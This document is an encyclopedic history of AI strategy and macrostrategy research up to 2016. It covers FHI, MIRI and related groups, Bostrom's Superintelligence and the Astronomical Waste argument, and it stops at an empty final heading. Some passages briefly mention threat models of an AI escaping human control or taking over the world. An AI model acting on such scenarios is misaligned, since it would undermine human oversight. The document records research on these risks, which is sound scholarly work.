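# AI Strategy and Macrostrategy Research Before 2017: Origins, Institutions and Methods

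## What AI strategy and macrostrategy researchers were trying to find out

AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. It covers when such AI might arrive, who might build it, how it might affect economies and the balance of power between states, and how people can usefully prepare. The subject developed between about 2000 and the end of 2016, mostly at two small organisations. One was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, which began work in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up at the University of Oxford in 2005.

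Some of the same people also did technical alignment research, the mathematical or engineering work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Before about 2015 they often called it Friendly AI research. Even if others did that work, strategy researchers could still ask whether the people building AI would have time to use a safe design if one existed, and whether a rival would cut corners and build AI first.

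### Basic terms

The machine at the centre of these questions was a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An early definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue could qualify, whether or not it was conscious. Companies and the scientific community could not, although they do things that no individual can, because Bostrom did not count them as intellects. He pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A chess program would not qualify either, because its abilities are too narrow.

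In *FAQ*, a post to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1998) distinguished two kinds of superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster. For example, a brain copied onto a computer and run at a thousand times normal speed could think a thousand times as many thoughts in a day. Strong superintelligence is qualitatively better than a human mind. No amount of speeding up a dog's brain would make it equal to a human's, and some people think a similar gap could exist between humans and a superintelligence. Bostrom warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

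An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI systems. The argument for expecting one goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. If a machine surpassed every human being at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. This argument gives a reason to expect feedback but does not establish how fast it would be, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Researchers came to use the term "takeoff speed" for how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

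These questions mattered to the Oxford and California groups because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page uses nearly the same definition. The word "permanently" in that definition excludes even a war that killed a billion people, if civilisation fully recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if humanity survived.

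AI strategy is part of a wider field called macrostrategy. FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), includes two definitions of macrostrategy. Bostrom defines it as the study of how the things people do now might affect the way humanity fares in the long run. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, defines it as investigating "which crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" for humanity's future. A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn a judgement about which course of action is best. Sandberg's definition is closer to a description of the researcher's task, which is to look for considerations that everyone has missed. Both definitions assume that people can learn something reliable about outcomes that may be centuries away. FHI's staff did not treat that assumption as settled, and according to Sandberg, finding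 out how far it was true was one of the institute's long-term interests.

AI was the largest branch of macrostrategy, but the field also included seemingly unrelated topics. The institute's page lists superintelligence alongside population ethics, human enhancement, game theory and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a vast and old universe shows no sign of other civilisations. The Fermi paradox is relevant to humanity's prospects because, if life begins often and yet nobody has spread across the stars, something must usually stop it, and that obstacle could lie in humanity's future as well as its past. The *Macrostrategy* entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), lists AI alongside atomically precise manufacturing and whole brain emulation, which means copying the working structure of a brain into software.

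A macrostrategist might ask whether the next researcher should work on AI or engineered pandemics, while an AI strategist has provisionally chosen AI and asks how to get through its arrival. Bostrom moved from macrostrategy to AI strategy while writing one book. Sandberg recounts that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the AI chapter grew out of control and the book became *Superintelligence* (2014).

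### Forerunners

The ideas are older than the institutions. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of them in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He credits Alan Turing with expecting, in 1951, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, and he dates Good's first account of an intelligence explosion to 1959. The famous version, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". This opening is surprising because people now cite the paper mainly in arguments about danger, though Good did add the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge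 predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether people could avoid this and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive. Five years later Bostrom argued from estimates of the brain's processing power and the growth of computer hardware that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Much of the debate in between happened by email. The extropians list, which started in 1991, gathered transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human abilities. Its contributors included Bostrom, Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to start the Singularity Institute. The later research groups drew heavily on people who had met there.

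### The questions on the table in 2012

In a mailing-list post of August 1998, Bostrom was already asking the question behind the whole field: what can people do to make superintelligences as likely as possible to help humans rather than harm them? He did not think computer scientists could answer it alone, and called for help from economists, philosophers, sociologists, military strategists, legislators and even science-fiction writers.

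The question is too big to work on as a whole, and trial and error is not an option because a civilisation cannot run several intelligence explosions and choose the best outcome. Researchers had to break the problem into parts that they could reason about in advance. The most useful record of how they did so is *AI risk & opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong from 1 April 2012 that set out about two dozen questions the community wanted answered.

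The first question listed, in no order of importance, was how to predict technology. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had a reliable method for long-range technological forecasting. One suggestion was to study old predictions to see whether forecasters with certain temperaments, or in certain settings, had done better. Forecasts mattered because the choice of strategy depended on timing. A plan that needs thirty years of institution-building is of little use if advanced AI arrives in ten, and a crash programme may be a waste if it arrives in a hundred.

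Another question was which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. Differential technological development means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so as to change the order in which they arrive. Muehlhauser's test case was whole brain emulation. A copied human brain would at least start out with human motives, which might make it a safer first step than an AI written from scratch. But engineers could also learn enough from the neuroscience that emulation requires to build brain-inspired AI before anyone had copied a whole brain, and such an AI would have no particular reason to share human values. Working on emulation might then bring about the more dangerous technology sooner. Two further questions on the list concern this risk: how strongly neuroscience contributes to AI as opposed to emulation, and whether a safe route to emulation exists at all.

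The list also included the question of what was safe to publish. Bostrom had used the term "information hazard" for true information that can do harm when it spreads, and Muehlhauser wondered whether some work on AI risk, including certain strategic questions about government intervention, belonged in that category. From the mid-2000s, the Singularity Institute withheld most of its technical research, partly because it feared speeding up AI in general. A drawback of this policy was that outsiders could not correct arguments they had not seen.

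The list has only one question about arms races, which is what could reduce the risk of one. Researchers feared that developers who expected to lose a race would skip precautions to stay in it. The list also has related questions about how people worried about AI should deal with governments and corporations, whether Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over molecular nanotechnology held any lessons for them, and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that careful researchers could take their time.

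| Question in the 2012 list | What an answer would have changed |
|---|---|
| How fast will takeoff be, and how much does it depend on slow real-world experiments? | Whether people could still correct mistakes once the process had begun |
| Which problems must humans solve, and which can they leave to an AI? | How much philosophy and design work had to come first |
| How does AI compare with other existential risks? | Whether to work on AI at all |
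| What is strategy work worth next to direct technical work? | How to divide a very small staff |
| How can anyone be sure that a Friendly AI team will be altruistic? | Whom to fund and whom to trust |

The last row reflects an assumption behind much of the list, that a small, dedicated group would build the AI, possibly one that the readers themselves would form or finance. Muehlhauser asked how to recruit for a Friendly AI team, how much to spend on its security and how to know its motives. The list does not mention unemployment, the distribution of wealth or the drafting of laws, although Bostrom had wanted economists and legislators involved fourteen years earlier. At a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, participants had taken the assumption further by asking whether a team could do its research on a seastead, a floating settlement at sea.

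Muehlhauser's list shows which questions one well-placed insider considered open, but it is a weaker guide to priorities. He asked readers to pick the three to five questions that analysis was most likely to help answer and to send in more, which suggests the inquiry was at an early stage.

### Later labels, and the break in 2017

The term "macrostrategy" is newer than the work it describes. Sandberg writes that it emerged only in FHI's later years, and it was in use by 2016, when Bostrom gave a talk titled *Macrostrategy*. The talk's abstract (Bostrom, 2016) refers to maximising the expected value of the long-term consequences of present actions, which is recognisably what FHI had been doing for a decade. The name is still not fully settled. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes FHI as an early example of an organisation doing such work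 but adds that "there's no single agreed term for it".

The term "AI governance", meaning the norms, policies and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, became common only in 2017. Sandberg's report nevertheless lists a model of AI races that FHI first issued in 2013 under that heading. In a draft that circulated in 2017, the political scientist Allan Dafoe still called the whole field "AI strategy" and used "AI governance" for one of its four parts. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) uses the latter term for the whole field, which it defines as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". That is a fair description of what earlier writers had meant by AI strategy. Dafoe distinguishes governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which deals with how engineers build it.

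Three events make 2017 a natural place to stop. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held its Asilomar conference on AI that year. Dafoe joined FHI and established the Governance of AI Program, which grew into FHI's largest team. In July he finished the first draft of the research agenda, which divided the field into technical, political and institutional questions. Sandberg says that the field now had "a name, a plan, and a home". A newcomer could join a programme and work on a problem that someone else had defined, whereas the handful of people in the field before then had mostly chosen their own questions and terms.

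One could argue for an earlier date, since *Superintelligence* brought the subject a wide readership in 2014 and the Future of Life Institute held its first AI conference, in Puerto Rico, in 2015. Some work was also still in progress at the end of 2016. Katja Grace and colleagues, for example, surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field that year and published the paper in May 2017.

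## The research groups and how they grew, 2000 to 2016

### The Singularity Institute

The oldest of the groups is the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught twenty-year-old, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its original aim was nearly the opposite of its aim today. The founders wanted to "accelerate to smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible", as MIRI later put it, and they meant to build it themselves. According to Timelines Wiki's volunteer-compiled *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it started work on Flare, a programming language for AI development, which it cancelled in 2003.

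Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and MIRI dates its turn towards alignment research to the same years. The plan to build an AI remained. If a superintelligence would be safe only if its designers worked to make it safe, people who understood this had a new reason to want to design it themselves.

The institute's ambition to build an AI shrank gradually, as its mission statements show. In 2007 its stated mission was "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". A year later it helped to start OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI led by the institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. In 2010 it added the goals of fostering a research community and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. The 2013 version put building an AI last, after research,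 raising awareness and giving advice, and only "as necessary".

The public knew the institute mainly for its events and its writing. Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004, moved it from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and launched the Singularity Summit at Stanford the following year. The summit ran every year until 2012, with talks on AI, brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine. The institute then sold it to Singularity University. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on human reasoning, first on Overcoming Bias and from February 2009 on LessWrong. Overcoming Bias was a group blog that FHI and Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Many people who spent a few weeks at the institute under its Visiting Fellows Program had first heard of it through LessWrong.

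The organisation behind all this was small and not very well run. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen nearly $119,000 from it, and by the end of the year she was its chief compliance officer. Luke Muehlhauser also started as an intern, in April 2011. He noticed how inefficient the organisation was, became executive director that November, and began making it more professional.

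The institute's strategy research rarely took the form of academic papers. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the speed of an intelligence explosion in a series of blog posts. In October 2009 the institute launched The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors could build a mathematical model of their own expectations about future technologies. In 2013 and 2014 the institute, by then renamed MIRI, recorded 75 conversations with outside experts about AI safety, strategy and existential risk, stopping when Muehlhauser judged that the returns were diminishing. By then MIRI was putting most of its effort into the mathematics of alignment, and Oxford had become the main site of strategy work.

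### FHI's first years

Sandberg thinks the most surprising thing about FHI is that it started at all. Academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and an obvious home discipline, and in 2005 research on the long-term future of humanity had none of these. But the subject interested James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who had written more than a hundred books and saw the twenty-first century as "make or break".

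In *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), the journalist Tom Ough describes how Bostrom won Martin over. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty when he learned, through the philosopher Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to pay for research on the future. He took his case to the university's fundraising office. In the version FHI staff liked to tell, he also sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors and talked about existential risk until Martin was convinced. Bostrom can no longer remember which dinner happened when. Martin's 2005 gift was then the largest in Oxford's history, and a small part of it paid for FHI for three years.

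FHI belonged to the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School. The school's other institutes worked on specific topics, and FHI's job was to look out for long-term issues that cut across them. Administratively, though, FHI came under the Faculty of Philosophy, an arrangement that later caused a great deal of trouble. It shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in Littlegate House, in central Oxford.

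Apart from Bostrom, the group had three salaried researchers. One was Sandberg, who started in January 2006. He had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and knew Bostrom from the extropians list. The group's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to examine the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The Oxford researchers took the part on cognitive enhancement, or ways to improve memory, attention and other mental abilities. The project had little to do with AI, but the subject interested them and they needed the grant. Sandberg recalls that they produced what the project required while creating "a protected space" for the questions they cared about most.

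Dependence on grants also affected what FHI published and whom it hired. Members felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal work, and outside faculty sat on the panels that chose new researchers. FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. That was a lot for so few people, but Sandberg concedes that a fair part of it may have served the grants more than the institute's aims. In a LessWrong comment that he reproduces, an FHI member explained that without unrestricted money the staff had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work, which potential donors might then hold against them.

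In 2008 FHI also held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published a book of essays with the same name through Oxford University Press. The book covered threats including AI, asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky, who until then had worked entirely outside academia, spoke at the conference and wrote for the book. His contributions included a chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk. Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in forming an academic community around such risks, which people had mostly studied one at a time until then.

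### How *Superintelligence* was written and received

FHI members had talked about the dangers of AI for years, but the subject was not a core part of their academic research until Bostrom's book on existential risk turned into a book on AI. While he wrote it, between 2009 and 2014, much of the institute also shifted its focus to AI.

An internal study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, discussed the drafts, and its members wrote their own papers on questions that came up. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, also joined in 2011. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, was already one of Bostrom's researchers.

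Conferences in these years brought FHI into contact with people trying to build AI. In January 2011 FHI held the first Winter Intelligence Conference, its first explicitly about AI, and circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to attendees. One of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The second Winter Intelligence Conference, in December 2012, ran in parallel with AGI-12, that year's meeting of researchers working towards general AI, and included FHI's own sessions on the impacts of such systems. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference in Oxford on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote. Sandberg gives the philosopher Vincent Müller much of the credit for these meetings.

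FHI worked differently from most university departments. Researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. There were few planning meetings. People argued in front of the whiteboards that covered the walls of the main room. Bostrom worked from the afternoon into the small hours, and staff learned not to knock on his door. Contracts lasted two or three years, and perhaps 30% of staff had theirs extended. Sandberg argues that FHI could take a chance on unusual candidates only if their contracts were short, because Oxford could hardly ever dismiss anyone. But many people had to leave just as they had learned how the place worked.

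*Superintelligence*, which warned that machines far more capable than people might escape human control, became a *New York Times* bestseller, which is unusual for a dense work of philosophy. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public, and Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of his time and once Bostrom's landlord, reportedly considered it important. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee, and a month later the *New Yorker* ran a long profile of him. Sandberg writes that staff often worried about too much media attention, which took up time and spread misunderstandings of their work.

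Praise and sales show that the book reached people, but not that it was right. Drexler, who was also at FHI, made one of the more substantial criticisms in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected that too much AI safety research imagined future AI as a single agent with its own goals, when a collection of AI services could deliver many of the same benefits with less danger. Seth Baum, who runs a small think tank on catastrophic risk, told Ough something similar. He thought the picture of one system breaking out and taking over the world was outmoded, because AI seemed to be developing as many systems. But he added that "it feels a little harsh" to call the earlier picture a mistake, since Bostrom wrote before there was much AI to observe, and that the technology might still turn back in that direction.

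Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, was harsher about the institute's work as a whole. She thought much of it was low quality, and that it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers when the same institutions and incentives produce all of them. People at FHI usually answered that looking for these deeper causes was reasonable but unlikely to bring quick results for a small institute.

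The book may also have sped up what it warned against. Altman co-founded OpenAI a year after it appeared, and Ough suggests that executives like him might have taken the power of advanced AI less seriously if Bostrom had described it less vividly. We can't know what would have happened without the book, and Bostrom says only that it is too early to tell whether FHI's influence was good or bad.

### Finding a topic and handing it on

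Sandberg describes the institute's method as a kind of gardening. Researchers looked for a neglected topic, worked on it in "the sheltered FHI greenhouse" until they could show that progress was possible, attracted good people to it, then left it to others and moved on to the next one. In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom had similarly called the research agenda "opportunistic", meaning that FHI would choose questions that people could analyse and whose answers would most help humanity to steer its future.

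| Topic | What FHI did first | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Held a workshop in May 2007 and published a technical roadmap in 2008 | Neuroscientists and makers of microscopes outside FHI; a second Oxford workshop took stock in 2023 |
| Automation of jobs | Housed a programme, begun in 2011, in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs may be at risk | A separate Oxford Martin programme on technology and employment, later called the Future of Work |
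| Shared errors in insurers' catastrophe models | Worked with the reinsurance company Amlin and produced a scoring system for such risk in 2015 | A collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking |
| AI governance | Set up a programme under Allan Dafoe in 2017 | The independent Centre for the Governance of AI, from 2021 |

The gardening story slightly simplifies what happened. FHI took up the insurance question because Amlin proposed and funded it, and Sandberg admits it was not a natural fit. Human enhancement, the first big topic, fits the pattern better. By about 2010 the researchers had published what they wanted to publish, the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and AI and existential risk looked more urgent. The governance programme outgrew FHI, but it left Oxford to escape university rules. FHI never handed on AI risk itself, which remained central to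 its work from about 2011 until the institute closed.

FHI was usually not alone at the start of a field. Sandberg acknowledges that on many topics, outside associates did most of the work of building the field. FHI gave them a stable place to visit and debate ideas, which mattered a good deal because no university had a department for their subjects.

### New groups, 2011 to 2016

For its first six years, FHI had no close counterpart in academia, and the Singularity Institute was the only other organisation of any size with similar concerns, but this changed quickly afterwards.

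The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) came out of the field of risk analysis, unlike the other groups. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risks of every kind. Baum, an engineer and geographer in New York, became its executive director. GCRI describes itself as a think tank that connects scholars with people who deal with risk in government and industry. AI was only one of its subjects, and according to the Future of Life Institute, one of its main interests was how survivors of a catastrophe would find food, keep warm, get electricity and rebuild.

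The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Their launch statement, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, mentions dangers from AI, biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. The founders argued that the difficulty of assessing these risks was itself a cause for concern, given what was at stake. Rees had been warning about such risks since his book *Our Final Hour* (2003), and he told the South China Morning Post that the main threats to humanity now "come from people, not from nature".

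Some histories understandably misdate CSER to 2013. Its founders announced it in November 2012, but it had neither premises nor long-term funding then and took some time to become a working centre. FHI's *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* recounts that Price then wrote to FHI to suggest joint grant applications, and that the two groups sent their first to the European Research Council in January. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who Sandberg says was able to work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge, did much of the work of setting up the centre and became its first executive director.

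Other new groups were more specialised. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of the Foundational Research Institute to 2013 and that of AI Impacts to 2014. The Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, studied how to prevent suffering on a vast scale in the far future, including suffering that advanced AI might cause. AI Impacts collects evidence and expert opinion about what to expect from AI and when. According to Ough, it grew out of a project Katja Grace started with the alignment researcher Owain Evans and others.

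The Global Priorities Project was a joint effort of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that developed alongside the effective altruism movement. Its staff studied how governments should prioritise policies and handle unprecedented technological risks. They worked more closely with officials than FHI usually did. For example, they and Finland's foreign ministry organised a workshop that led to a report on diplomacy and existential risk.

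The Future of Life Institute did the most to bring AI researchers into the discussion. Its founders in 2014 included the physicist Max Tegmark and, again, Tallinn. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI for researchers from universities and companies. MIRI helped organise it, and a sizeable group from FHI attended. The institute then ran its first round of research grants, mostly with money from Musk. People at FHI and MIRI had spent years trying to persuade AI researchers to take their concerns seriously. At the conference such researchers discussed those concerns openly, and the grants then funded work on them, which made the subject much easier to take up.

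One of those grants paid for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), which FHI set up with Cambridge to develop policies that governments and companies could adopt to reduce the long-term risks of AI. SAIRC began work in 2016, as did the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a much larger centre based in Cambridge, with FHI as one of its partners. The Leverhulme Trust, a long-established British research funder, funded the larger centre, which studied near-term effects of AI as well as distant ones. Meanwhile, Dafoe, a political scientist who studied war and peace, was running a small research group at Yale on the global politics of AI, a field that had had very few political scientists.

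By the end of 2016, someone who wanted to work on AI strategy could apply to several groups, but many of the same people were behind them, and only GCRI had clearly independent origins. Tallinn helped to found two of the groups and gave money to MIRI, Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from FHI to CSER, and FHI was a partner in most of the new British ventures.

### What became of the groups

Dafoe's Governance of AI Program, which began at FHI in 2017, left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says bluntly that it left to escape the Philosophy Faculty administration's restrictions.

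FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, with around 40 staff in Littlegate House. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. Researchers on short contracts kept leaving, and FHI could not replace them. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Staff gave many examples. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it, and an administrator jokingly named that amount of work an "Oxford". Hiring senior people from outside philosophy was nearly impossible. Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers were offered money to extend their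 Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world, but they could not find a workable way for the university to accept it.

Former staff have also described what FHI got wrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that during his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In one trivial case, described in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the bill every month. A more serious criticism came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's training programme for young researchers. He resigned in August 2021 with a letter in which he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg agrees that they "did not invest enough in university politics". Niel Bowerman, a former assistant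 director, thought the faculty's philosophers wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world".

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email he had sent to the extropians list in 1996. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He published it because he had heard that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Some colleagues nevertheless thought that the email and the wording of the apology had further damaged FHI. Bostrom says that when he later asked whether the affair had played a part in FHI's closure, the university said no and told him that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage the institute.

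Oxford has said very little in public. Chris Timpson, who chaired the faculty from 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short statement that it regularly reviews "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Almost everything known about the quarrel therefore comes from people who worked at FHI, and what they admit about themselves is probably more reliable than what they say about the faculty. The freeze came more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the decline. The subject matter alone does not explain the decline either, because the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional institute in the same faculty that also studied the long-term future, outlasted FHI. At the farewell gathering, Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would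 have been enough.

MIRI survived, but its purpose is now the opposite of its original one. Its leaders grew pessimistic about alignment research in 2020 and began to focus on public communication in 2023. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. In 2024 it started a programme on technical AI governance, which brought it back to questions close to those on Muehlhauser's list. At the end of that year MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of financial reserves and several new teams. GCRI has had a harder time. It ended 2024 with its smallest team ever, and Barrett has moved to an advisory role, though Baum (2026) was still its executive director in July 2026.

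FHI's former staff have spread out, mostly within the same field. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI, and Drexler still works on AI strategy and governance. Sandberg has joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where he can study about as wide a range of subjects as he did at FHI. The closest thing to a successor in Oxford is Forethought, a non-profit independent of the university. Its researchers study how the world might get through the transition to superintelligent AI, and according to Ough they include Ord, his former assistant Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, with an entirely new staff. Bostrom told Ough that he had had enough of academia, and he is now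 principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, outside the university.

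## How researchers decided which questions mattered most

The few researchers in macrostrategy could not study the whole future of humanity, so they needed a way to choose their questions. Bostrom conceded in *Superintelligence* that there was "no established methodology" for this kind of work, but he and his colleagues tended to reason in a similar way. They stated a goal and picked an action that seemed to serve it, then looked for a consideration that would make the action harmful, then for another that would reverse the verdict again, and so on. They were trying to find the "sign" of the action, meaning whether more of it would make the world better or worse. When the sign became unclear, they stopped recommending the action and either did more research or chose something that looked good whatever the answer turned out to be.

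### Delay and extinction

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) examines what humanity loses by taking longer to spread into space. Stars are already burning, and nobody is using their energy. Bostrom roughly estimated how many people that energy could support, counting only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, a planet-sized computer might draw enough power from each star to perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷. Together, these computers could simulate 10³⁸ people at any one time, or about 10³⁸ lives per century. Each second of delay therefore means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could simulate a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more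 than ten trillion lives a second.

Despite this apparently overwhelming case for faster technological progress, Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody could realistically change the date of colonisation by more than years or decades, whereas extinction would lose everything.

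He did not show his working for that figure, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose the resources last T years and support v lives a year, and humanity survives with probability p. If colonisation starts d years late, the expected number of lives is p × v × (T − d). The delay therefore reduces the expected number by p × v × d, while a one-percentage-point cut in risk raises it by about 0.01 × v × T. These are equal when d = 0.01 × T / p. Since p is at most 1, the acceptable delay is at least 1% of T, which is 10 million years if T is a billion.

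The number of lives, v, cancels out of the comparison between speed and safety. The choice therefore depends only on how long the future lasts and whether later lives count as much as earlier ones, not on whether simulated people are possible. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a hundred million. But v does matter in a comparison with something like famine relief, which Bostrom also made. He thought a standard utilitarian should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

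According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used his paper's title to mean the loss from humanity expanding into space late, but later writers usually use it to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space.

### What the argument assumes about ethics

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living and that creating such lives makes the world better. It also assumes that a good life does not count for less because many other people have one, or because it happens later. Bostrom thought people could relax some of these premises. For example, they could value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, as long as a significant part of what they value adds up across people.

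He also thought the argument could still hold if the future were discounted somewhat, but the length of delay that a given cut in risk justifies depends heavily on the discount rate. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, and humanity is more likely than not to survive anyway, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only a year or two.

The conclusion also changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because of the years of life it takes from those people, which Bostrom estimated at an average of 40 for each of the six billion people then alive. He put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so existential risk would be one very important cause among several.

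But some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, perhaps because researchers find a way to stop ageing. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how poor technological forecasts have been. Anyone who cares mainly about existing people then has a reason to hurry, because more of them die of old age with each year of delay.

Bostrom returned to this problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In its simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only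 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%. When Bostrom allowed for safety improving over time, the best delay was usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk was very high and safety improved slowly.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the position of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. The 97% figure is easy to misread as a recommendation. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that it may be one component of a more plausible view. Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it.

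### A chain that keeps reversing

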